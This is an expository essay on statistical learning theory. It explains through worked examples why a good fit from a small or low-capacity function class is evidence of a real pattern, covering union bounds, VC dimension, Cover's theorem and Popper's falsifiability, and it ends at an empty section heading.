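# Why a small class of functions that fits the data is evidence of a real pattern

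## The argument and its simplest proof

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule found from a limited number of examples will also hold for new ones. The theory began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) recount in *Statistical Learning Theory*. They describe its purpose as partly practical, since it led to new methods of classifying data, and partly philosophical, since it was meant to explain what entitles anyone to draw conclusions from data. One of its central ideas is that if only a few of the rules a person is prepared to consider could fit the data, and one of them does, then coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

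The difficulty behind this idea, that some formula fits any set of points, is much older than the theory. In section 6 of the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686; modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2004), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined someone drawing points haphazardly on a page. He held that some single formula generates a line through all of the points in the order they were drawn. He used this to argue that whatever world God had made, it would have followed some rule, and that people call a thing irregular only because the rule it fits is very complex. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) replace the points with spots of ink from a shaken quill pen and apply the passage to science. They argue that since some equation passes through any scatter of spots, the existence of an equation is no evidence of a law of nature. An equation counts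 as a law only if it is simple, and they then ask what makes an equation simple.

A physicist faces the same difficulty when she measures the weight of several objects and the force needed to pull each one across a rough surface, and finds that the measurements lie close to a straight line. A sufficiently wavy curve passes through every point exactly, while the line misses most of them by a little. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's account, she still prefers the line. She argues that the points could not lie so close to a line by chance, and she attributes the small misses to measurement error. Most people would agree with her, but it is not obvious that she has a better reason than taste.

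Statistical learning theory gives her a reason based on the whole set of equations she was choosing from, not just the one she chose. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) state the argument informally in *Elements of Causal Inference*. If the set is "so rich that it can fit most conceivable data sets", it is no surprise that some member fits the data at hand, and the fit is not evidence of a regularity. But if she restricted the set beforehand so severely that its members could explain only a few of the data sets that might have turned up, and one member still explains the actual data, she has reason to believe that she has found a regularity. This version of the argument depends on how many data sets the members of the set could have fitted between them, and it takes further argument to connect that with simplicity.

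### Rules, classes and errors

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary with a traveller who arrives on a Pacific island and has never eaten a papaya. She wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. To make the counting easy, suppose she grades both colour and softness from 1 to 10. She buys some papayas, grades them, eats them and writes down the results. Each papaya gives her one example, consisting of an input (the two grades) and a label (tasty or not).

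A *rule* is a function that gives a label for every input, including combinations of grades she has never seen. Many authors call it a "hypothesis". A *function class* is the set of rules she is willing to choose from, and she has to settle it before she sees the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest rectangles, where a papaya is tasty if its colour and its softness each fall within a chosen range of grades, and not tasty otherwise. On a ten-point scale there are 55 ways to choose a lower and an upper grade, so this class contains 55 × 55 = 3,025 rules. The class of all possible rules on her 100 combinations of grades contains 2^100, more than 10^30.

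The *training error* of a rule is the share of the observed examples that it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The traveller cares about the true error, but she can calculate only the training error of a rule, because the true error depends on all the papayas on the island.

A standard example shows that a low training error does not by itself indicate a low true error. Suppose papayas vary continuously in colour and softness, so that no two match exactly, and half of them are tasty. A learner could use a rule that gives every papaya she has tasted its correct label and calls all others bad. The rule's training error is zero whatever she has tasted, but its true error is one half, the same as guessing by coin flip. Kanade (2017), in the lecture notes *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, writes the same kind of rule as a computer program with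 one line for each observation, and notes that the problem with such an "explanation" is that it is as long as the data.

The training error is evidence about the true error only if the papayas she has eaten are related to the ones she will eat. The usual assumption is that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that all of them, old and new, are drawn independently from one unchanging source. The source may be any probability distribution over inputs and labels, so two papayas with the same grades may differ in taste.

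Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept the i.i.d. assumption for a large collection of digits handwritten by many different people. They reject it for drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists therefore hand-pick the few compounds they test, which do not represent the rest. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a philosophical treatment, Sterkenburg (2026) reports that the statistician Peter Grünwald is fairly optimistic about how often the assumption is realistic, while Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. He also points out that it plays the role philosophers since Hume have given to the "uniformity of nature". The assumption does not settle the problem of induction, because the memorising rule has a true error of one half even when the examples are perfectly i.i.d. The traveller therefore needs to restrict her class as well.

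### What "real" means here

In these theorems, a pattern is real only in the sense that the rule expressing it has a low true error, meaning that the rule will rarely be wrong on new examples from the same source.

The pattern need not be causal. Peters and colleagues describe two genes, A and B, whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait of an organism. If the activity of gene A is around 6, we can expect the trait to measure between 12 and 16, and the activity of gene B allows an equally good prediction. A laboratory could then delete either gene, reducing its activity to 0. If gene A influences the trait, deleting it will change the trait drastically. If a third gene drives both gene B and the trait, deleting gene B will leave the trait unchanged. No amount of passive observation can distinguish the two cases, and both patterns are equally real by the standard of true error.

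The pattern may also fail to hold in data from a different source. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of a vision system that recognises cows with high accuracy but may miss a cow on a beach, because cows and beaches seldom appeared together in its training pictures. Likewise, the traveller's rule could be useless on the next island even if it is excellent on hers.

### The perfect forecaster

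A forecasting example shows how to calculate the probability of a coincidence. Suppose that 1,024 people each predict whether the stock market will rise or fall on each of the next ten days. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of predictions. If each person picks a different one, exactly one person will get all ten days right, whatever the market does, so that perfect record is no evidence of skill. Suppose instead that somebody names one forecaster before the ten days begin, and that the market moves like a fair coin. The chance that this forecaster gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so a perfect record would call for an explanation.

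Both people have the same record, but the number of sequences tried was different in each case. If ten forecasters make ten different sequences of calls, the chance that one of them has a perfect record is 10 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent, and it rises in proportion to the number of different sequences. If 1,024 forecasters do not coordinate and each tosses a coin for every call, some sequences will repeat and others will be missing, and the chance that at least one forecaster is perfect is about 63 per cent.

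Abu-Mostafa, in his lecture course *Learning From Data*, tells this as a swindle by post. Each week for five weeks, a letter correctly predicts the result of a football match, and then the sender asks for $50 for the next prediction. The sender has posted all 32 possible series of predictions for five games. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg discusses the stock-market version, the parable of the Baltimore stockbroker, in *Betting On Math*, an extract from his book *How Not To Be Wrong*. He looked for evidence that the fraud ever took place and found none, apart from a television stunt with horse races by the magician Derren Brown. But he did find a similar practice that is legal. Investment companies often start many funds privately, open the successful ones to the public and quietly close the others. Once open to the public, the surviving funds perform about as well as the median fund.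 The buyer sees a good record and does not know how many chances the company had to produce one.

The same count works for papayas. Suppose taste has nothing to do with colour or softness, and each papaya is tasty or not as if by the toss of a coin. Twenty papayas can then come out in 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally probable ways. The traveller's 3,025 rectangles can match at most 3,025 of these, so the chance that any rectangle fits all twenty is at most 0.3 per cent. If one does fit, she can be fairly confident that taste is not a coin toss. But a rule that is right only 70 per cent of the time also beats a coin toss, and it might fit a small sample perfectly while still leaving her with a lot of bad papayas later. She therefore needs a limit on the chance that any rule worse than a standard she chooses will fit her whole sample.

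### The proof

Let H be a function class containing a finite number of rules, |H|. Choose an error level ε, say 0.1, and call a rule bad if its true error is above ε. The proof gives an upper bound on the probability that at least one bad rule fits all n examples.

A bad rule chosen before the examples are drawn labels each one correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the rule labels all n correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1 and n = 100, this is 0.9^100, or roughly 1 in 38,000.

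The traveller, though, is looking for any rule in her class that fits, so her worry is that at least one of the bad ones does. Here probability theory offers the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. The class contains at most |H| bad rules, and each of them fits with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Therefore

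P(some bad rule in H fits all n examples) ≤ |H| (1 − ε)^n.

This addition completes the proof, and it is valid however the rules are related to one another. Two rectangles that differ by one grade agree on nearly every papaya, so a sample that makes one look perfect will often do the same for the other. The sum then counts the same unlucky samples more than once and overstates the probability of drawing one, which does not invalidate an upper limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David draw the set of all possible samples as a large disc, with an oval inside it for each bad rule, containing the samples that would make that rule look perfect. More examples shrink every oval, and a larger class adds ovals. The area that the ovals cover together can never exceed the sum of their areas.

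With probability at least 1 − |H|(1 − ε)^n, every rule in the class H that fits all n examples has a true error of at most ε. Because this holds for all such rules at once, we can choose among them by any method, even after examining the data.

With ε = 0.1 throughout, the limit for 1,000 rules and 100 examples is about 0.027, so a bad rule would rarely fit every example by chance. For a million rules and the same 100 examples, the formula gives about 27, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With a million rules and 200 examples, the limit falls to about 0.0007, so doubling the number of examples more than offsets a thousandfold increase in the number of rules.

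The reason is that the number of rules multiplies the limit once, while every new example multiplies it by 0.9. Solving for n makes the exchange rate visible. If δ is the probability of a misleading sample that the traveller is willing to accept, then (using the fact that 1 − ε is never larger than e^−ε) it is enough to have

n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on the theory of deep learning, describes this logarithm as accounting for the extra data needed to search through the class. At ε = 0.1, doubling the class requires about seven more examples.

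For the 3,025 rectangles and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 127 papayas. For the class of all rules on her grades, it requires 740. There are only 100 combinations of grades, so if all are equally common, she will have eaten about seven papayas of each by then and will have little left to predict. The formula still works in a sense for the unrestricted class, but only by requiring her to see nearly every combination first.

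A finite class can also be far larger than this. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all rules that a C++ program of at most 10^9 bits can compute, and call it a reasonably mild restriction. The theorem applies because the class is finite, but at ε = 0.1 it requires about seven billion examples. They also note that rectangles with continuous edges become a finite class once a computer stores each edge as a 64-bit number. There are then at most 2^256 rectangles, and 1,821 papayas are enough. If the edges are exact real numbers, the class is infinite and counting its members doesn't help, so we need another measure of its capacity to fit data.

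### What the proof used

We must choose the function class before seeing the data, because the first step of the argument calculates the chance that a bad rule fits before any examples exist. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress this condition because it looks like a technicality but is where the reasoning most easily goes wrong. Suppose the traveller eats her 100 papayas, writes down the rule that memorises them, and declares that her function class contains only this rule. The formula would give 1 × 0.9^100, and she would conclude that her rule is almost certainly good. But she built the rule from the examples, so the probability that it fits them is 1 however bad it is, and the first step fails. Naming the perfect forecaster "in advance" on the eleventh day is the same mistake. The traveller may use what she learned from earlier papayas to design the class, as long as she does not count those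 papayas among the n.

The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. Independence lets us multiply the probabilities. If the traveller buys all 100 papayas from one tree, she may in effect have a single example, in which case 0.9^100 is far too small an estimate of the chance that a rule with 10% true error fits them all. Because every example comes from the same distribution, a rule is as likely to err on an old example as on a new one. Without that, "true error" would have no fixed meaning.

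There must also be enough examples for the size of the class. By the formula, the number needed grows with the logarithm of |H|. A perfect fit on too few examples is no better evidence of a real pattern than the football oracle's letter.

The final result is a probability about the draw of the examples, calculated before the draw. Sterkenburg warns that it is easy to misread. The figure of 0.027 is not the probability that the particular fitting rule the traveller has found is a bad one.

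Textbooks often state a premise that is missing from this list. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David assume that some rule in the class has a true error of zero, so that their learner will always find a rule that fits. This assumption is common in the more computational branch of the field, and Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls it very strong. The inequality does not need it, because it concerns only bad rules that fit, not whether any rule will fit. Suppose that two quite different kinds of papaya on the island are tasty, firm green ones and soft orange ones. No single rectangle covers both without taking in many bad fruits in between, so all 3,025 rules may have a true error above 0.1. If they do, the small class still protects the traveller from false discoveries, but the theorem implies that after 127 papayas she will, with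 probability at least 99 per cent, have no rule that fits.

She can then settle for the rule with the fewest mistakes, and a companion theorem covers this case. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf derive it by the same addition over the class, from an inequality due to Chernoff and Hoeffding about how far an average can stray from its expected value. The probability that *any* rule in the class has a training error and a true error more than ε apart is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

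true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

A theorem of this form is a *generalisation bound*. It gives an upper limit on the true error, equal to the training error plus a margin that grows with the class and shrinks with the number of examples. After 127 papayas, with δ = 0.01, the margin is 23 percentage points, compared with 10 for a rectangle that made no mistakes. The traveller would need 666 papayas to bring it down to 10 points. The margin is wider because a rule is much more likely to beat its true error by chance when some mistakes are allowed than when none are. On 127 papayas, a rule with a true error of 35 per cent will have a training error of 25 per cent or less roughly one time in a hundred, whereas a rule with a true error of 10 per cent will make no mistakes about one time in 650,000.

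If the best rectangle is wrong about a quarter of the island's papayas, more tasting will bring the training error of her chosen rule closer to its true error, but both will stay near 25 per cent. To do better she has to change the class, and she can't tell from the number of rules alone which other class of 3,025 would suit papayas.

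## Straight lines and sine waves: measuring an infinite class

Straight lines, like rectangles with exact edges, form an infinite class. Suppose the traveller plots her papayas on a chart, with colour along one axis and softness up the other, draws a line across it, and predicts that every papaya on one side will be tasty. Unlike the physicist's line, which ran close to her points, this one divides the points into two groups. If two lines differ so slightly that they divide the papayas she has eaten in the same way, she cannot tell them apart from her data. The chance of a coincidence therefore depends on how many different ways the lines can label her papayas as tasty or not, which is a finite number because she has finitely many papayas.

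### Counting labellings instead of lines

Three papayas have 2^3 = 8 possible labellings. If the three do not lie in a straight line, lines can produce all eight. A line can separate any one papaya from the other two, and either side can be the tasty one, which gives six labellings. A line with all three on the same side gives the other two, "all tasty" and "all bad".

Four papayas have 16 possible labellings, and lines can produce at most 14 of them. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all three. Each case rules out two of the 16 labellings.

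Thomas Cover, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the count for any number of points in a report for the US Air Force, Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. He published it more widely the next year in Cover (1965), *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. For n points in the plane, no three of them on one line, the number of labellings that lines can produce is

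2(1 + (n−1) + (n−1)(n−2)/2).

The formula does not depend on where the points are. The geometry behind it is older, and Cover traced the usual proof to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

Orhan (2014) explains the result in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Suppose that lines can label the first n papayas in L(n) ways, and the traveller then eats one more. Each of the L(n) labellings can be extended with at least one label for the new papaya. It can be extended with both labels if some line that produces it can pass through the new papaya, because shifting that line slightly puts the papaya on either side. So the increase is the number of ways that lines through the new papaya can label the old ones. If she rotates a line about the new papaya through a full turn, it crosses each old papaya twice and produces 2n different labellings. Hence L(n+1) = L(n)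 + 2n, and the sequence runs 2, 4, 8, 14, 22, 32.

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings that lines produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 | 0.04% |

If a coin toss decided whether each of 20 papayas was tasty, the probability that some line would separate the tasty ones from the bad ones is 382/1,048,576, or about 0.0004. A line that fits all 20 therefore gives the traveller good reason to reject the coin-toss explanation. If she had eaten only three papayas, a separating line would have been certain to exist, so finding one would not have been evidence against it.

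Lines reach the halfway mark at six points. Cover showed that if someone keeps adding randomly labelled points, a line can separate six of them on average before it fails, which is two for each of the three numbers that define a line. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in the textbook *Neural Smithing* that the third number is the line's offset, which adds a dimension because the line need not pass through the centre of the chart.

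The same count shows how often the old labels determine the next one. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two lines that separate the old points correctly can put it on opposite sides. Of the 382 labellings that lines can give to 20 papayas, 40 leave the twenty-first ambiguous. If all 382 are equally probable, the chance is about nine in ten that every line fitting the first 20 papayas gives the next one the same label. With two papayas, all four labellings leave the next one ambiguous.

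Cover's theorem also applies to curves whose adjustable numbers enter the equation only as multipliers. Ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas together form a family with six such numbers. They can produce 33,328 labellings of 20 points in general position, so the chance of a coincidental perfect fit rises from 0.04 per cent for lines to about 3 per cent. A traveller who allows these curves therefore needs more papayas for a perfect fit to be as strong evidence as it is with lines.

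Reed and Marks warn that real inputs may not be in general position, and that if a physical process determines the labels, nearby points tend to share them. A line can separate two well-separated clusters however many points they contain. The argument still holds, because the coin-toss calculation is meant to show that such data do not behave like coin tosses.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

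A function class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of those points. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded the theory in the Soviet Union.

Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of three because they shatter some set of three points but no set of four. They fail on three points in a row when the middle one has a different label from its neighbours, but the definition requires only one set of three that they shatter. Shattering a set means separating every labelling of it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that one line separating one labelling does not show that lines shatter the set.

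The traveller's rectangles with exact edges have a VC dimension of four. If four papayas sit at the points of a diamond, a rectangle can enclose any selection of them and leave out the rest. Among any five papayas, a rectangle that encloses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also enclose any others, so no rectangle can classify those as tasty and the rest as bad.

### Why the labellings stop doubling

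Each new point doubles the number of possible labellings. Up to its VC dimension, a class can keep pace with this on suitable points. What happens afterwards is surprising, because one might expect a class that misses two labellings out of 16 to go on missing only a small share. In fact the number of labellings it can produce drops from exponential to polynomial growth. If the VC dimension is d, the number of labellings of n points is at most

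C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. Once n is larger than d, this sum grows roughly like n to the power d.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a slightly weaker version of the lemma in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), having drafted their results in 1966 and announced them in 1968. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published the lemma in 1972, and it is now usually named after them.

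The proof resembles the one for lines. Each labelling that the class can give to the first n−1 points extends to the last point with one label or with both. If the labellings that extend with both included every labelling of some d of the n−1 points, the class would shatter those d points together with the last one, which is impossible for a class with VC dimension d. The labellings that extend both ways therefore form a class with VC dimension at most d−1. So the maximum for n points and dimension d is no more than the maximum for n−1 points and dimension d, plus the maximum for n−1 points and dimension d−1. Pascal's triangle grows by the same rule, which gives the sum above.

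A class with a VC dimension of three can label 1,000 points in at most about 167 million ways, whereas the number of possible labellings has 302 digits. Rectangles with exact edges can label 20 papayas in at most 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible ways. So if each papaya's taste were decided by a coin toss, the chance that some rectangle would fit all 20 would be at most 0.6 per cent. The limit was 0.3 per cent for the 3,025 rectangles on a ten-point scale, so allowing infinitely many rectangles has only doubled it.

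### A second sample that nobody draws

We cannot replace the number of rules in the finite-class bound with the number of labellings. Two lines may label all the papayas the traveller has eaten identically and still have different true errors, because they differ on papayas she has not eaten. The sum over the class would have to count them as separate rules, and the class contains infinitely many rules.

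Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample as large as the first, which later authors call a ghost sample. Suppose the first sample of n papayas is misleading about some line, meaning that the line's training error and true error differ by more than ε. If nε² is at least 2, the line's error on the second sample will be within ε/2 of its true error at least half the time. When it is, the line's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability that the first sample is misleading about some line is therefore at most twice the probability that some line's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

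This exchange removes the rest of the island from the problem. The disagreement depends only on 2n papayas, so all lines that label those papayas alike now count as one. For a single labelling, the traveller can imagine putting all 2n papayas in one pile, shuffling them and dealing them into two batches. Because the examples are i.i.d., every deal is equally probable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that the mistakes fall unevenly enough to make the batches differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/8). Adding this up over the labellings gives

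P(some rule's training and true errors differ by more than ε) ≤ 4 N(2n) e^(−nε²/8),

where N(2n) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on 2n points. If the VC dimension is finite, N(2n) grows polynomially while the other factor shrinks exponentially, so with enough examples the product approaches zero. If the class can produce all 2^(2n) labellings, N(2n) grows faster than the other factor shrinks, and the inequality is useless.

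Later proofs improved the constants. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen quote a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in a class of VC dimension h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

With δ = 0.05, the margin added to the training error is as follows.

| VC dimension h | Examples n | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.06 |
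| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.63 |

The 1971 inequality combined with the lemma gives 0.45 for lines and 1,000 examples, so the improvement is large. But a traveller who uses lines still needs about 3,000 papayas to reduce the margin to 10 percentage points.

Even if a rule from the class in the last row of the table labelled all 10,000 examples correctly, the bound would still allow it an error of 63 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss. With fewer than about 2.7 examples per unit of VC dimension, the margin exceeds 1. A bound that allows an error of 100 per cent or more is *vacuous*, since it excludes nothing.

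A rule can be good even when the margin is large, because such bounds tend to be loose. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give two reasons for this. The VC dimension does not depend on the source of the data, so the bound has to hold for the worst possible source. The bound also has to hold for every rule in the class at once, so the worst rule determines it, although sensible learning methods tend not to pick that rule. Capacity measures based on how well a class fits random labels on the actual inputs usually give tighter bounds.

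### When no guarantee is possible

For rules that give yes-or-no labels, finite VC dimension is necessary as well as sufficient, a result textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's version, the rule with the lowest training error is certain to approach the best rule in the class as the number of examples grows, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The best rule in the class may still be poor, as it was for the traveller whose island had two kinds of tasty papaya.

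The bound above proves one direction. To prove the other, suppose the class shatters sets of every size and the traveller plans to eat n papayas. An adversary chooses 2n kinds of papaya that the class shatters, makes them equally common, and tosses a coin for each kind to decide whether it is tasty. Some rule in the class is right about all 2n kinds, because the class can produce every labelling. But the traveller sees at most n of the kinds, and their labels give her no information about the rest. On average she will be wrong on half of the kinds she has not seen, so her true error averages at least a quarter, whatever method she uses. The adversary can do this for any n, so no number of papayas fixed in advance is enough.

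An infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee that holds for every source, but a particular source may still allow one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found a necessary and sufficient condition for a single source. The average logarithm of the number of labellings that the class can produce on a random sample, divided by the sample size, must fall to zero as the sample grows. If every papaya on the island has one of 100 combinations of grades, even the class of all possible rules can produce at most 2^100 labellings, however many papayas she eats, so the condition holds.

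### One number that can store any labels

The VC dimension of lines in the plane is three. If we write a line in Cover's way, with two weights and an offset, it also takes three adjustable numbers, or parameters, to fix the line and its tasty side. Cover's count gives the same match for every family whose parameters enter only as multipliers, so a lecturer at the University of Toronto goes a little too far in telling students that the match for lines and their higher-dimensional counterparts is "just a coincidence". Outside those families, the VC dimension and the number of parameters can be completely different.

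The standard example of a class with only one parameter but infinite VC dimension is the set of rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(ax). The parameter a sets how fast the wave oscillates.

One number can hold any set of labels. For example, suppose the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 are labeled bad, bad, tasty and bad, in that order. Writing 1 for bad and 0 for tasty, starting from the last point, and then adding a final 1 gives 10111. Let a = 10111π, and let a positive value of sin(ax) mean tasty. The sine of a non-whole multiple of π is negative when the whole-number part of the multiple is odd and positive when it is even. At 0.1, ax is 1011.1π, and 1011 is odd, so the label is bad. At 0.01 the multiple is 101.11, so the label is also bad. At 0.001 it is 10.111, whose whole-number part is even, so the label is tasty. At 0.0001 it is 1.0111, so the label is bad.

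Multiplying by the input moves the decimal point to the digit that belongs to that input, and the sign of the sine depends on whether that digit is 0 or 1. The final 1 only keeps the multiple from being a whole number, where the sine would be zero. The recipe works for any labels and any number of points, and each additional point needs one more digit. A sine wave that fits 20 labels in this way has stored them without learning anything from them, like the rule that memorises every papaya.

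Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, extended the idea to a smooth formula with a single parameter that reproduces any list of numbers to any chosen accuracy. He used it to draw animals, generate a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" and make small colour pictures of aeroplanes and frogs. His construction writes all the data in binary, one value after another, as the digits of a single number. Doubling a number in binary shifts its digits one place to the left, so repeated doubling brings each value to the front in turn. For 1,000 values at 8 bits each, the parameter needs about 2,400 decimal digits. There are no meaningful digits after the last stored value, and Boué points out that the formula can't be expected to generalise.

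The infinite capacity comes from the unlimited precision of a real number. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) contains a similar construction for graph neural networks, which take networks of nodes and links as input. A single parameter of roughly b bits is enough to shatter a set of b graphs, so the capacity grows with the number of bits, not the number of parameters. *Coresets for Data Discretization and Sine Wave Fitting* (2022) shows that the capacity of sine waves is finite without unlimited precision. If the frequency is a whole number from 1 to N, the VC dimension for n data points is only of the order of log(nN).

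A computer that stores a as an ordinary 64-bit number can likewise represent at most 2^64 waves. These can shatter at most 64 points, since shattering k points takes 2^k different rules. By the finite-class formula, if one of these waves fits 490 examples with no mistakes, we can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that its true error is at most 10 per cent. So a scientist who limits the frequency in advance can treat a sine wave's good fit as evidence.

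Capacity can also be much smaller than the number of parameters. Suppose the inputs lie within a ball of radius R and a learner considers only flat boundaries that stay at least a distance ρ, the margin, from every point. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf bound the VC dimension at about 4R²/ρ² + 1. If the margin is a fifth of the radius, the bound is 101, even if each input consists of a million measurements and each boundary therefore has more than a million parameters. They also note that the theorem requires the learner to define the class by a margin chosen before seeing the data, which practitioners often overlook. In practice, people see how wide the margin is only after fitting the data, and allowing for that takes further theory.

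### Popper's degrees of falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper had a related idea decades earlier. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he held that a scientific theory must be refutable by observation, and he wanted to compare theories by how easily observations could refute them. One of his measures was a theory's "dimension", which is d if no set of d observations could refute the theory but some set of d+1 could. He valued simple theories because they are easier to test.

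Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compared this measure with the VC dimension. Both are based on the idea that fitting the data doesn't support a class that could have fitted any data. In Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's terms, a class with a finite VC dimension becomes falsifiable once there are enough points, and four points are enough for straight lines.

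In *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, Balduzzi proves a theorem based on this common core. He considers the share of labellings that a theory cannot explain a more direct measure of falsifiability than the VC dimension. One of his measures compares exponents. Twenty points have 2^20 labellings and lines explain about 2^8.6 of them, so the falsifiability of lines is 1 − 8.6/20 = 0.57 on 20 points. On 1,000 points it is 0.98. He proves that as this figure approaches 1, the best way of choosing a rule from past data comes to predict about as well as the best rule in the class, though that rule may itself predict poorly.

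Popper's definition and the VC dimension give different answers for lines. A line can separate any two points whatever their labels, but three points in a row labelled tasty, bad, tasty refute the claim that a line separates the tasty from the bad. So the Popper dimension of lines is two, while their VC dimension is three. The gap grows with the number of dimensions. If the inputs are people's weight, height and waist size, and the theory is that a flat plane separates women from men, the VC dimension is four and the Popper dimension is still two. A woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm refute the theory, because their measurements lie on a straight line with the man in the middle.

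The two dimensions differ in who chooses the points. Popper's dimension depends on the fewest observations a critic needs to refute the theory when she chooses where to place them. The VC dimension is the largest number of observations a defender can place so that no labels refute the theory. For lines, a critic needs three points, and a defender can place three safely but not four.

Corfield and colleagues consider whether Popper made a mistake. They suggest that he might have avoided the discrepancy for lines by insisting that nobody can measure a position exactly, since three points would then never lie in a straight line. But they find no sign that he had thought of this, and it would not fix his other errors. For example, he gave the theory that all planets move in ellipses a dimension of five. By his own definition it is two, since no ellipse passes through three points in a straight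 line, and if positions cannot be measured exactly, it is three.

Popper also equated falsifiability with the number of free parameters, and he described sine oscillations as simple without asking how many points it would take to refute them. The sine class shows the mistake, because it has one free parameter but infinite VC dimension. Corfield and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that sine waves shatter *any* finite set of points on a line. No frequency gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the signs plus, plus, minus, plus, because a sine that is positive at 1 and 2 and negative at 3 must be negative at 4. But infinite VC dimension requires only that the class shatter at least one set of each size, so their conclusion about Popper stands.

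Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, also suggest a more charitable explanation of the gap, that Popper may have been concerned with a different activity. Statistical learning theory considers a learner who receives examples passively and wants to know how far to trust a rule on further examples from the same source, whereas Popper's scientist actively looks for a case that will refute the theory. Seldin and Schölkopf find concepts closer to Popper's, though still some way from them, in the study of learning by membership queries, where the learner picks an input and asks for its label.

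This proposal also accounts for another disagreement between Popper's view and VC dimension. Popper held that a theory with a wider domain is more falsifiable, because a critic has more places to look for a counterexample. But widening the domain of a function class can only raise its VC dimension or leave it unchanged, because there are more places to find a set of points that the class shatters. If the VC dimension rises, the class is harder to falsify by that measure.

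The charitable reading gives no reason to rely on a theory that has survived its tests. Popper refused to say that passing a test makes a theory more probable. Yet people trust the predicted date of the next solar eclipse, and Corfield and colleagues argue that a philosophy of science should be able to explain why. They suggest that a generalisation bound might have satisfied him, because it concerns the probable accuracy of a theory's predictions, not the probability that the theory is true. The i.i.d. assumption limits this suggestion, however, because a scientist who seeks out hard cases is not drawing examples at random.

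*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) applies the VC dimension to a case where the defender really does choose the points. Alice has a theory of how people choose between uncertain prospects, and she designs the questionnaire that will test it. Bob, a journal editor, suspects that she has chosen questions for which her theory could explain any combination of answers. If the questionnaire has more questions than the VC dimension of her theory, he can dismiss that suspicion, because any set of that many questions has some combination of answers that her theory can't explain.

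Basu and Echenique calculate how many questions three well-known theories require. In expected utility theory, people act as if they assigned a probability to each possible state of the world and chose the prospect with the best average payoff. With ten states, 11 questions are enough. Choquet expected utility relaxes the requirement that the probabilities add up in the usual way, and it needs more than 250 questions for ten states and more than 180,000 for twenty. In the max–min theory, people hold several sets of probabilities and judge each prospect by the set that makes it look worst. With three or more states, the theory's VC dimension is infinite, so no questionnaire is long enough to satisfy Bob by its length alone. Economists devised both of the looser theories to accommodate choices that contradict expected utility, but because these theories are more flexible, their agreement with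 the data is weaker evidence. Basu and Echenique conclude that anyone who wants to test the max–min theory this way needs to restrict its parameters or know precisely how the questions were chosen.

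## A small class of long, arbitrary rules

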